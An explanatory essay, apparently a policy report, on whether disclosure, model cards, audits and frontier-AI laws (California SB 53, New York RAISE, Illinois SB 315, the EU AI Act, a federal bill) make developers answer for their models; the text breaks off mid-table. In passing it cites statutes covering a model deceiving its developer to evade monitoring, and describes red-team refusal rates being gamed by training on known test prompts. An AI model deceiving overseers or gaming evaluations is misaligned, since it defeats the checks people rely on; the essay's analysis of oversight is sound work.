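# Do transparency and audits hold AI developers accountable?

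## What accountability requires and what transparency and audits supply

AI accountability is the effort to make the people and companies behind AI systems answer for what those systems do. Governments and companies mostly pursue it through published documents, outside tests and audits. An audit is an examination of a system or a company against a stated standard. Most of the current argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several US state laws define these developers by the computing power used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how to audit such companies, uses performance instead and counts systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors have worked for longer on narrower systems, such as hiring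 software and online platforms, so a good deal of the evidence comes from those audits.

Transparency and audits produce information, but whether they hold developers accountable depends on what people do with it. Judging whether they do requires a definition of accountability strict enough that some arrangements fail it.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

Discussions of accountability usually start from a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was studying whether the European Union had an accountability problem. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as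 a parliament, a court or an audit office.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is merely providing information. But he prefers the broader word "consequences", because an ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone and still gets people redress. The forum need not act alone. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament then presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. Transparency by itself doesn't meet this definition, because open records help a forum do its work but don't guarantee that any particular forum will look at them.

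Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta, the charter that limited the English king's powers in 1215. The barons elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom can go to the king, declare an offence and claim redress. The whole body backs them and may enforce the charter "with all their might", meaning with an army. The four barons could only petition the king if they had no army behind them. Their right to be heard also matters, because without it the king would face only a standing threat of war.

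Deborah Johnson, an ethicist of technology at the University of Virginia, accepts most of Bovens's account but thinks it describes practices that already exist, and so works poorly when an actor denies owing anyone an explanation. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022) discusses a manufacturer that releases chemicals into the local water supply. Residents demand to know which chemicals, and the company refuses because no law obliges it to answer. It would be odd to conclude only that the company is not accountable. Johnson treats accountability as a social practice whose purpose is to constrain power, and people build such practices by demanding explanations, arguing over them and sometimes penalising the bad ones. Residents who keep asking may help to create an obligation that later companies accept.

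On this view, an algorithm can't be the accountable party because it can't hold an obligation or face a penalty. Revealing how it works helps only if someone uses what they learn to hold its designers and users to account, and that person needs norms to judge them by. After a bridge collapses, investigators can check whether the failed beam met the manufacturing standard and whether the designers specified the right dimensions, because engineers already have rules for both. Johnson found few comparable rules for designing and using algorithms, so she called algorithmic accountability still "in the making".

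She is fairly hopeful about evasive reports. A company that answers complaints about pollution by describing its charitable giving has dodged the question, but in her view, replying at all reinforces the idea that it owes a reply. That seems generous, since the same report could just as well satisfy people who would otherwise have kept pressing for an answer.

### Four activities that share a vocabulary

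People in AI policy often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, blames this habit for mismatched expectations. It helps to distinguish four activities: publishing information, explaining a decision, testing a model, and auditing a company against a standard.

The usual form of publication, the model card, comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Mitchell and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases a machine learning model attach a one- or two-page record of who built it, its intended and unsuitable uses, and how it performed in tests, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. Their intended readers included policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use the card "to pursue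 remedies". A court or a regulator would still have to provide the remedy. The proposal also left developers a lot of discretion, because they could keep the section on training data to a minimum and did not have to reveal proprietary techniques.

Frontier developers now mostly publish system cards, which cover the trained network together with the filters, instructions and tools that a company adds before customers use it. Model cards cover the network itself, though Brundage and colleagues note that the two labels overlap in practice. Developers write both kinds of card.

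Explaining a decision informs the person affected but not the public. When a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant may want to know why, and EU data protection law gives people something like a right to an explanation. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that a company can in theory honour such a right without revealing trade secrets. But the applicant learns only the reason for one refusal, not how the software treats everyone else.

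A test, or evaluation, measures something about a model, such as how often it gets medical questions right. In red-teaming, testers attack the system to try to make it misbehave. Somebody still has to work out what the results imply about danger. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, calls this evidence analysis and doubts that one organisation should do both jobs, because they require such different skills.

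Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. They therefore excluded many academic papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract. The target can be a single model, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor can learn little from a model's good behaviour in tests about whether a thief could copy it, or about what the company runs internally and never releases. Auditors also need something specific to measure against, because if a company claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", they can confirm the claim without learning anything.

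### Who audits, and what they get to see

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and auditors with no contract with the company carry out third-party audits. Auditors with more access tend to publish less. Insiders can see nearly everything, but companies rarely publish what they find. An exception came in 2018, when the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Outsiders can publish freely but have to work with whatever information they can get. ProPublica reporters, for example, had no arrangement with the company Northpointe when they analysed its scores for predicting reoffending and showed that the scores wrongly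 flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

An older convention, described in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), classifies audits differently. In a second-party audit, a customer audits a supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent body is engaged to do the audit, sometimes at the audited company's expense. ProPublica's work would not normally count as an audit under this convention. Several AI laws also call a hired but independent auditor a third party, so when someone reports a "third-party audit", it is worth asking who chose the auditor and who paid.

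What an auditor can find also depends on access. The first four rows of the table below come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), and the last comes from the longer list in Brundage and colleagues. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send inputs and study outputs; try to trick the model by hand |
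| Some internal signals ("grey-box") | Use, for example, the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs to guide an attack |
| The full model, weights included ("white-box") | Search efficiently for inputs that break it, study its inner workings, retrain it to bring out dormant abilities |
| Internal records ("outside-the-box") | Check training data, methods and the company's own test results |
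| Staff | Compare written procedures with what people actually do |

One of these kinds of access doesn't necessarily include another. With a model's weights, an auditor can retrain it but can't tell whether managers overrode a warning, which meeting minutes might show. Most outside testing so far has relied on querying the model. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they placed the best existing practice on the lowest, where an audit typically spends a few weeks on one system.

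### One test result, followed to the end

Suppose that an invented developer, Halden, releases a model and reports in its system card that the model refused 98% of 1,000 requests for help in breaking into computer networks. For that figure to hold Halden to account, several things have to happen in turn. Halden publishes it, and somebody reads it. Somebody puts questions that Halden must answer, and somebody judges the answers against a standard. Then something follows for Halden, and Halden changes what it does. (Kun draws much the same sequence and includes the change at the end because penalties are only a means to better conduct.)

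The chain can break at publication. Halden chose the requests and the version of the model to test. If it later loosened a filter to please customers, the figure describes a system that nobody uses any more. Halden may also have published no card for a model that it runs only internally, even if that model did worse.

Even if the figure is sound, Halden has published it for the general public without directing it to any specific reader, which is the gap Bovens saw in transparency. Journalists may skim the card, and a large customer's security team may read it closely. A regulator's staff will read it if one of them is assigned to do so.

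A competent reader would notice that 98% leaves 20 requests that worked, and would ask whether Halden's testers tried each request once or kept trying. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, a person who tries fifty times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of getting through at least once. An academic can email Halden to ask, but Halden can ignore the email. She can also query the public model, though not the version behind the filter. An auditor hired by Halden can read the test logs if the contract allows it. Only somebody with the legal power to demand the logs, or enough commercial weight to insist on them, can make Halden answer.

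The auditor must then judge whether 98% is good enough. An auditor can quickly establish a breach if Halden's own safety policy promised 99% before any release. If the policy promised "robust safeguards", the auditor will probably write that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence of a serious problem, which is close to the sample wording that Brundage and colleagues offer for the lowest level of assurance. Readers also can't retrace the reasoning if the auditor read the logs in confidence and publishes only a verdict. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" but doesn't mean it as an accusation, since the auditor may have been allowed to see the logs only on condition of confidentiality.

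If the auditor finds a breach, the finding has to reach someone who can act on it, because auditors can rarely punish anyone themselves. That could be a regulator with power to fine Halden or halt the release, a court, or a customer ready to cancel a contract. Under a confidentiality agreement, the finding may reach only Halden, and Raji and colleagues warn that audited companies can ignore the results. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

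Even a penalty can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Halden could train the model to refuse those 20 requests and report 100% next time, even though a slightly reworded request would still work as well as before. Casper and colleagues describe this weakness in tests that rely only on queries, where a developer who knows the questions can change the answers without fixing the flaw.

Publishing supplies the figure, and explaining a decision answers one person's question. Testing improves the figure and lets outsiders check some of it without permission. An audit with good access and a real standard can produce a judgement, but the consequence has to come from someone with power over Halden.

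The chain can also work unseen. Bovens points out that actors often foresee a forum's bad opinion and adjust beforehand. Halden, for example, might delay a release because it expects a hard question from a regulator. An absence of fines therefore doesn't prove that disclosure has failed, although there would also be no fines if nobody were reading the cards.

People who study disclosure and audits disagree on three questions. The first is whether the information disclosed or uncovered leads to consequences in practice, given how governments and companies use these tools. The second is whether the tools draw attention away from the corporate, financial and political power behind the models. The third is whether the public needs them anyway.

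## What the law requires AI developers to disclose and have audited

Until recently, AI developers could largely choose what to publish. Three US states have now passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety documents, and the European Union has its own rules. A bill in Congress would replace the state requirements with federal ones. As of December 2026, only California's and the EU's requirements were in force.

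### The template that three states share

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that all three laws share the same core template.

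The table relies mainly on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
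| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally based this definition on computing power and switched to revenue in the amendment. As a result, a start-up that has raised billions and trained an enormous model, but sold very little, avoids the heavier duties until its revenue passes the threshold.

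All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that marks down job applicants over the age of 50 therefore creates no catastrophic risk under this definition, even if it rejects a large number of people.

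The central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. In Illinois it must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer, not the state, sets the danger thresholds. Because the developer is legally bound by what it writes, a company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little, which seems to encourage vague frameworks. But a developer can't quietly drop a promise, because it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

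Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. For companies that already publish system cards, the main changes are that they can no longer skip one and that a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk now breaks the law. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, an exception that the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists among the bill's late amendments.

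Much of the remaining information goes only to officials. Large developers in Illinois must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An earlier version of California's bill would have made assessments of internal models public, but legislators changed this to confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Starting in January 2029, the Illinois agency will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymise and aggregate the information, so readers may not be able to tell which companies were involved.

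The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Illinois counts the theft of weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied Halden's weights and nobody had been hurt so far, the theft wouldn't qualify. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring does count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California also narrowed its definitions in this direction by amendment. Theft of weights seems to me the clearest case for early warning, since any injuries would come later and the state would get no report before then.

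Employees may be the first to learn of a danger, and Illinois bars developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, or using contracts to silence them. These protections apply only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, although the state's general whistleblower law still covers everyone else. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any director accused in the report. California also protects whistleblowers, but legislators removed protections for contractors from the bill. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

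Each state's attorney general enforces its law. New York also gets an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue under its act. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passage, and New York's amendment cut fines of $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Earlier proposals in California and New York also included outside audits, which were later removed, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* for California and MultiState for New York.

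### The Illinois audit

Illinois restored the audit requirement in a bill that passed the state House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. No audit under this law has taken place, and none is due for more than a year.

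The audit checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Some summaries, such as Latham & Watkins's, describe it more broadly as a check on compliance with the act. Section 10 contains the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents and the whistleblower rules are in other sections, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had missed a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident.

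The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and recommend improvements, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe. If Halden's framework says that a model must refuse 95% of hacking requests before release, the auditor can confirm that Halden ran the test, got 98% and followed its own release procedure. If the framework required only 60%, the auditor could still confirm compliance. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have been given real authority. This might reveal that managers routinely ignore the safety team's objections.

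The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. Because the act refers only to materials, a developer could argue that it doesn't have to let the auditor interview staff or use the model itself. The developer is also allowed to make the auditor read documents on site, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions are sensible for documents about how a model might help build a weapon, but they make it hard for the auditor to recheck a doubtful point later.

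The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. *Who Audits the Auditors?* would classify this as a second-party audit.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The text sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well into 2028 or later.

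The attorney general and the emergency agency receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, they get that "with redactions" too. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit. But when deciding whether to sue, the attorney general's office would at first have only the copy the developer redacted.

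A critical report does not itself trigger a penalty, but the attorney general can seek a fine when a developer fails to follow its framework, and a signed list of material deviations would be a good starting point for that case. As with Bovens's audit office, someone else has to act on the finding. Here, that depends on the attorney general's office having staff who can understand the report.

### Who may audit, and the federal bill

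It is unclear who will do the audits in Illinois. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because accounting and compliance firms may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that would set standards and certify developers. Certified developers would get some protection from injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a mandatory public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

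The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than any of the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Its first level, like the Illinois law, would require a published framework and an annual compliance audit. The auditor would have access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records, and developers would have to send a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security unredacted copies of whatever they redact for the public. Theft of weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody had been hurt. The bill also covers rich start-ups better, because a company with $50 million in revenue qualifies if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years.

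The second level applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess them continuously and report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. It would also judge whether the company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives the verifier a standard to apply, which the Illinois audit lacks, though it is hard to see how anyone would measure either the benefits or the risk with much confidence. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard.

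The bill would require a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million per day. In return, states could no longer impose their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target, so Congress could displace the Illinois audit requirement before anyone has carried out an audit under it.

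The FRONTIER Act has not come close to becoming law. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was still pressing for a committee session to amend the bill and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. OpenAI endorsed parts of it in mid-September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Two days later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

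### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including adversarially), reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

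The act doesn't require an annual outside audit. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to give companies a way to show compliance, does call for independent evaluators in many cases. The more important difference from the state laws is that the European Commission can investigate directly. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Halden's reader, who noticed that 20 requests had got through, would be much better able to investigate them at the Commission than at a university.

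In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not its rules for general-purpose models. The postponed rules would apply to most high-risk uses by December 2027 at the latest, and to AI built into regulated products by August 2028. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

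### What a violation costs

Enforcement has had little time to develop. California's attorney general has been able to act since January 2026 and the Commission since August, while the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The two sides disagreed about what a sentence in the framework meant, and similar disputes are likely under a law that holds companies to their own documents.

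The state fines are very small compared with the companies' revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour, as Fortune reported that December in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. The maximum fine in New York or Illinois is $1 million for a first violation, about ten minutes of that revenue, and $3 million for a repeat violation, about half an hour. Illinois also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names their main owners. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is less than a second of OpenAI's revenue.

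Fines for several violations would add up, and other laws allow larger penalties. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is nearly three days of revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, that would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest single fine in Illinois.

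A violation might also have consequences beyond a fine. A lawsuit by an attorney general can make internal emails and test logs public, and executives may fear that more than the $3 million. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue, but it preserves existing remedies, so someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary claim and might use a published audit report as evidence that the company had ignored its own rules. Investors could argue that the company misled them about its safety practices. Banks and hospitals could require compliance with the framework in their contracts and end those contracts after a breach. These consequences will vary a good deal between companies, since a developer that sells mainly to cautious businesses has more to lose from a bad report than one whose users never hear about it.

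## The case for disclosure and independent audit

*Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026) is a short introduction to auditing by eleven scientists, lawyers, journalists and policy experts who call themselves the Marquand House Collective. They believe that audits can help people decide when to use an AI system, when to avoid it and how to improve it. HASTAC's review of the book, also titled *Auditing AI* (2026), quotes their claim that audits "move important questions" about collective values "into public dialogue".

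Danaé Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) that AI auditors usually work from outside the company, querying its system without permission. Financial auditors have an easier job because companies must hand over their records.

The method for auditing algorithms comes from research on discrimination, in which investigators send employers equivalent résumés under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and count the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed using this method on online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). Housing audits in the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, without drawing conclusions about any particular landlord. An audit of an algorithm usually examines one company's product, so that company can be asked to explain the results.

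### The airline that sorted the screen

American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised reservation system, in 1960. By the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on most airlines, including American's competitors. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it wasn't the best one. The staff began choosing sorting criteria that favoured American's flights, a practice they called "screen science". According to Sandvig and colleagues, the first result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives.

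Rival airlines compiled records of these search results, in what Metaxa considers one of the earliest known AI audits. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines at the time, and the Justice Department both investigated. American's president, Robert Crandall, didn't deny the bias and testified that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created" the system. In 1984 the Board required SABRE and similar systems to display flights without bias. It also required their owners to give anyone who asked the criteria for ordering flights and the weight of each.

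In this case, outsiders took measurements first, and disclosure came later as part of the remedy. The rival airlines were also unusually good auditors because they knew their own fares and schedules, could see when a better flight was missing from the top of the screen, and lost money each time this happened. Most people harmed by an algorithm have neither that knowledge nor that financial incentive.

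GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the rules reduced the extra ticket revenue that American and United, which owned a similar system, had been earning from their control of the screens. But the rules also required equal booking fees for all airlines, and the two companies complied by setting uniform fees that were several times what some rivals had paid before. GAO concluded that both still had significant market power. In June 1986 Delta accused American of a new bias in the way SABRE treated travel time. Delta estimated that diverting one $200 round trip a month on each of about 50,000 terminals would cost American's competitors $120 million a year, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

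SABRE is therefore good evidence that an audit can lead a regulator to restrict a specific practice, but weaker evidence that an audit can reduce a company's control of a market.

### Five ways information could change conduct

Defenders of disclosure and audits rely on several different mechanisms, and a document that works through one of them may be useless for another.

Embarrassment may lead a company to change course. In 2010 a researcher named Edelman found that Google's search engine always listed Google Health first for health-related keywords, although Google had said that it never hard-coded its results. Sandvig and colleagues report that Google stopped after the finding received some publicity. Google had made a public promise that an outsider could catch it breaking. Crandall, by contrast, openly defended what American was doing, so exposure alone gave him little reason to stop.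 Exposure also depends on outsiders being able to investigate. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. A developer can, for example, suspend the account of someone testing its model.

Customers can also refuse to buy. Metaxa wants people to ask for an audit before they sign a contract for an AI service, and a study by Metaxa's lab shows what they might learn. The researchers asked chatbots thousands of questions about US abortion law and checked the answers against each state's law. The chatbots were right about 78% of the time on average, but accuracy ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont. A clinic in North Dakota that saw only the average would greatly overestimate the chatbots' accuracy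 on its state's law.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that buyers can't reward careful developers unless someone credible checks safety claims, because careless developers can make the same claims while spending less. Insurers could encourage care by offering better terms to businesses that use audited models. But buyers need audits they can compare and a supplier they can switch to. Travel agents noticed SABRE's bias, yet an agent who cancelled a contract with American or United had to pay 80% of the fees due over the rest of its term. Buyers may also care little about harm to other people, since a software firm loses nothing when criminals use the same coding model it does to attack a hospital.

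Courts and regulators can use audits as evidence. Plaintiffs have long relied on résumé and housing tests in discrimination cases, and Sandvig and colleagues note that researchers keep these studies simple, often reporting plain percentages, so that a judge can follow them. Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, observe that audits can support consumer-protection cases even when no law requires an audit. Audits can also help in settlement negotiations. Metaxa describes advising a human rights lawyer who was negotiating with a social media platform whose content filters allegedly discriminated against some groups of users. The platform had told him that it couldn't reduce the bias or track improvement over time. Metaxa told him that it could, and described the evaluations he should demand. Even an excellent audit helps in these ways only if a law or contract already covers the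 developer's conduct.

Evidence can also lead to better rules later. In the past, disasters have often prompted them. The United States made approval of new drugs mandatory only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. *Marquand* offers a gentler example in LYFT, a system for deciding which patients should be first in line for a kidney transplant. Audits measured how its results differed by age, gender, geography and race, which led to a public debate about who should get a chance to live longer. Frontier models could follow the same path only if developers' reports are comparable enough for officials to see a pattern and lawmakers are willing to act on it. *Book*, by J. Nathan Matias, another of the eleven authors, draws a comparison with food safety in the nineteenth century, when rebuilding trust also took a popular movement that lasted decades.

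The fifth mechanism works inside the company. If staff must write down how they decide whether to release a model, they need a procedure, and someone has to put their name to it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the term "reviewability" for keeping documents and system logs that let someone check later whether a company obeyed the law. Brundage and colleagues think that a developer that expects an outside review may build safeguards earlier, and that independent auditors would relieve safety teams of some of the pressure to approve a product in time for its launch. If staff write the document after managers have decided to release the model, they are only recording the decision. Staff must expect someone to compare the document with the logs, because otherwise vague wording is the easiest way to comply.

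### Why some defenders want more than publication

Several of these mechanisms depend on published information being true and reasonably complete. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced the state's SB 53, addresses this problem with the motto "trust but verify". It cites tobacco companies, which misled the public about smoking even though evidence was available, and concludes that transparency needs independent verification. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

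Brundage and colleagues think developers should publish more, which a law could require. But they argue that publishing more can't solve the problem, because developers have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. A detailed account of a model's safeguards would help people get around them, and details of how a model might assist with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, and the answers to biology questions may themselves be dangerous. Privacy law and export controls also restrict the release of some other material.

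Other industries handle secrecy by letting a few outsiders see confidential information and report their conclusions. Financial auditors work this way, and so do the security specialists companies hire to break into their networks. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the same for frontier AI, under a non-profit body that would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's credentials. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI systems and would benefit from the demand for audits. This is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't weaken the argument about secrecy.

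### What the auditors would examine

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. New York's and California's laws leave out the last kind. Brundage and colleagues checked their list against 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm. They deliberately left out what they call structural risks, including economic transformation and the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI. An incident database is a poor check on that choice, because a slow loss of skills doesn't produce an incident to log.

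Auditors would examine the company's models, security systems, computing hardware and decision-making, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the whole. Suppose an auditor confirms that the flagship model of Halden, the invented developer, refuses 98% of hacking requests. Halden may also have given a business partner an early version with weaker filters. It may connect the flagship to a new tool next month that makes the old result irrelevant. Two harmless-looking requests in separate conversations may add up to a working attack. If thieves copy the model's weights from a badly protected server, they can run it without any of the filters the auditor tested.

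Hardware records also help the auditor find out what Halden hasn't mentioned. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power. If Halden can't account for a large share of its chips' time, its record-keeping may be poor, or it may be training something it doesn't want the auditor to see.

### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level indicates how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusion. It does not measure safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The table summarises the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose.

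| Level | What the auditors have | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | The auditors found no glaring problem in this system | Practice may differ from the documents; dangerous abilities may need more skill to bring out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some of the model's internal signals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rule | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
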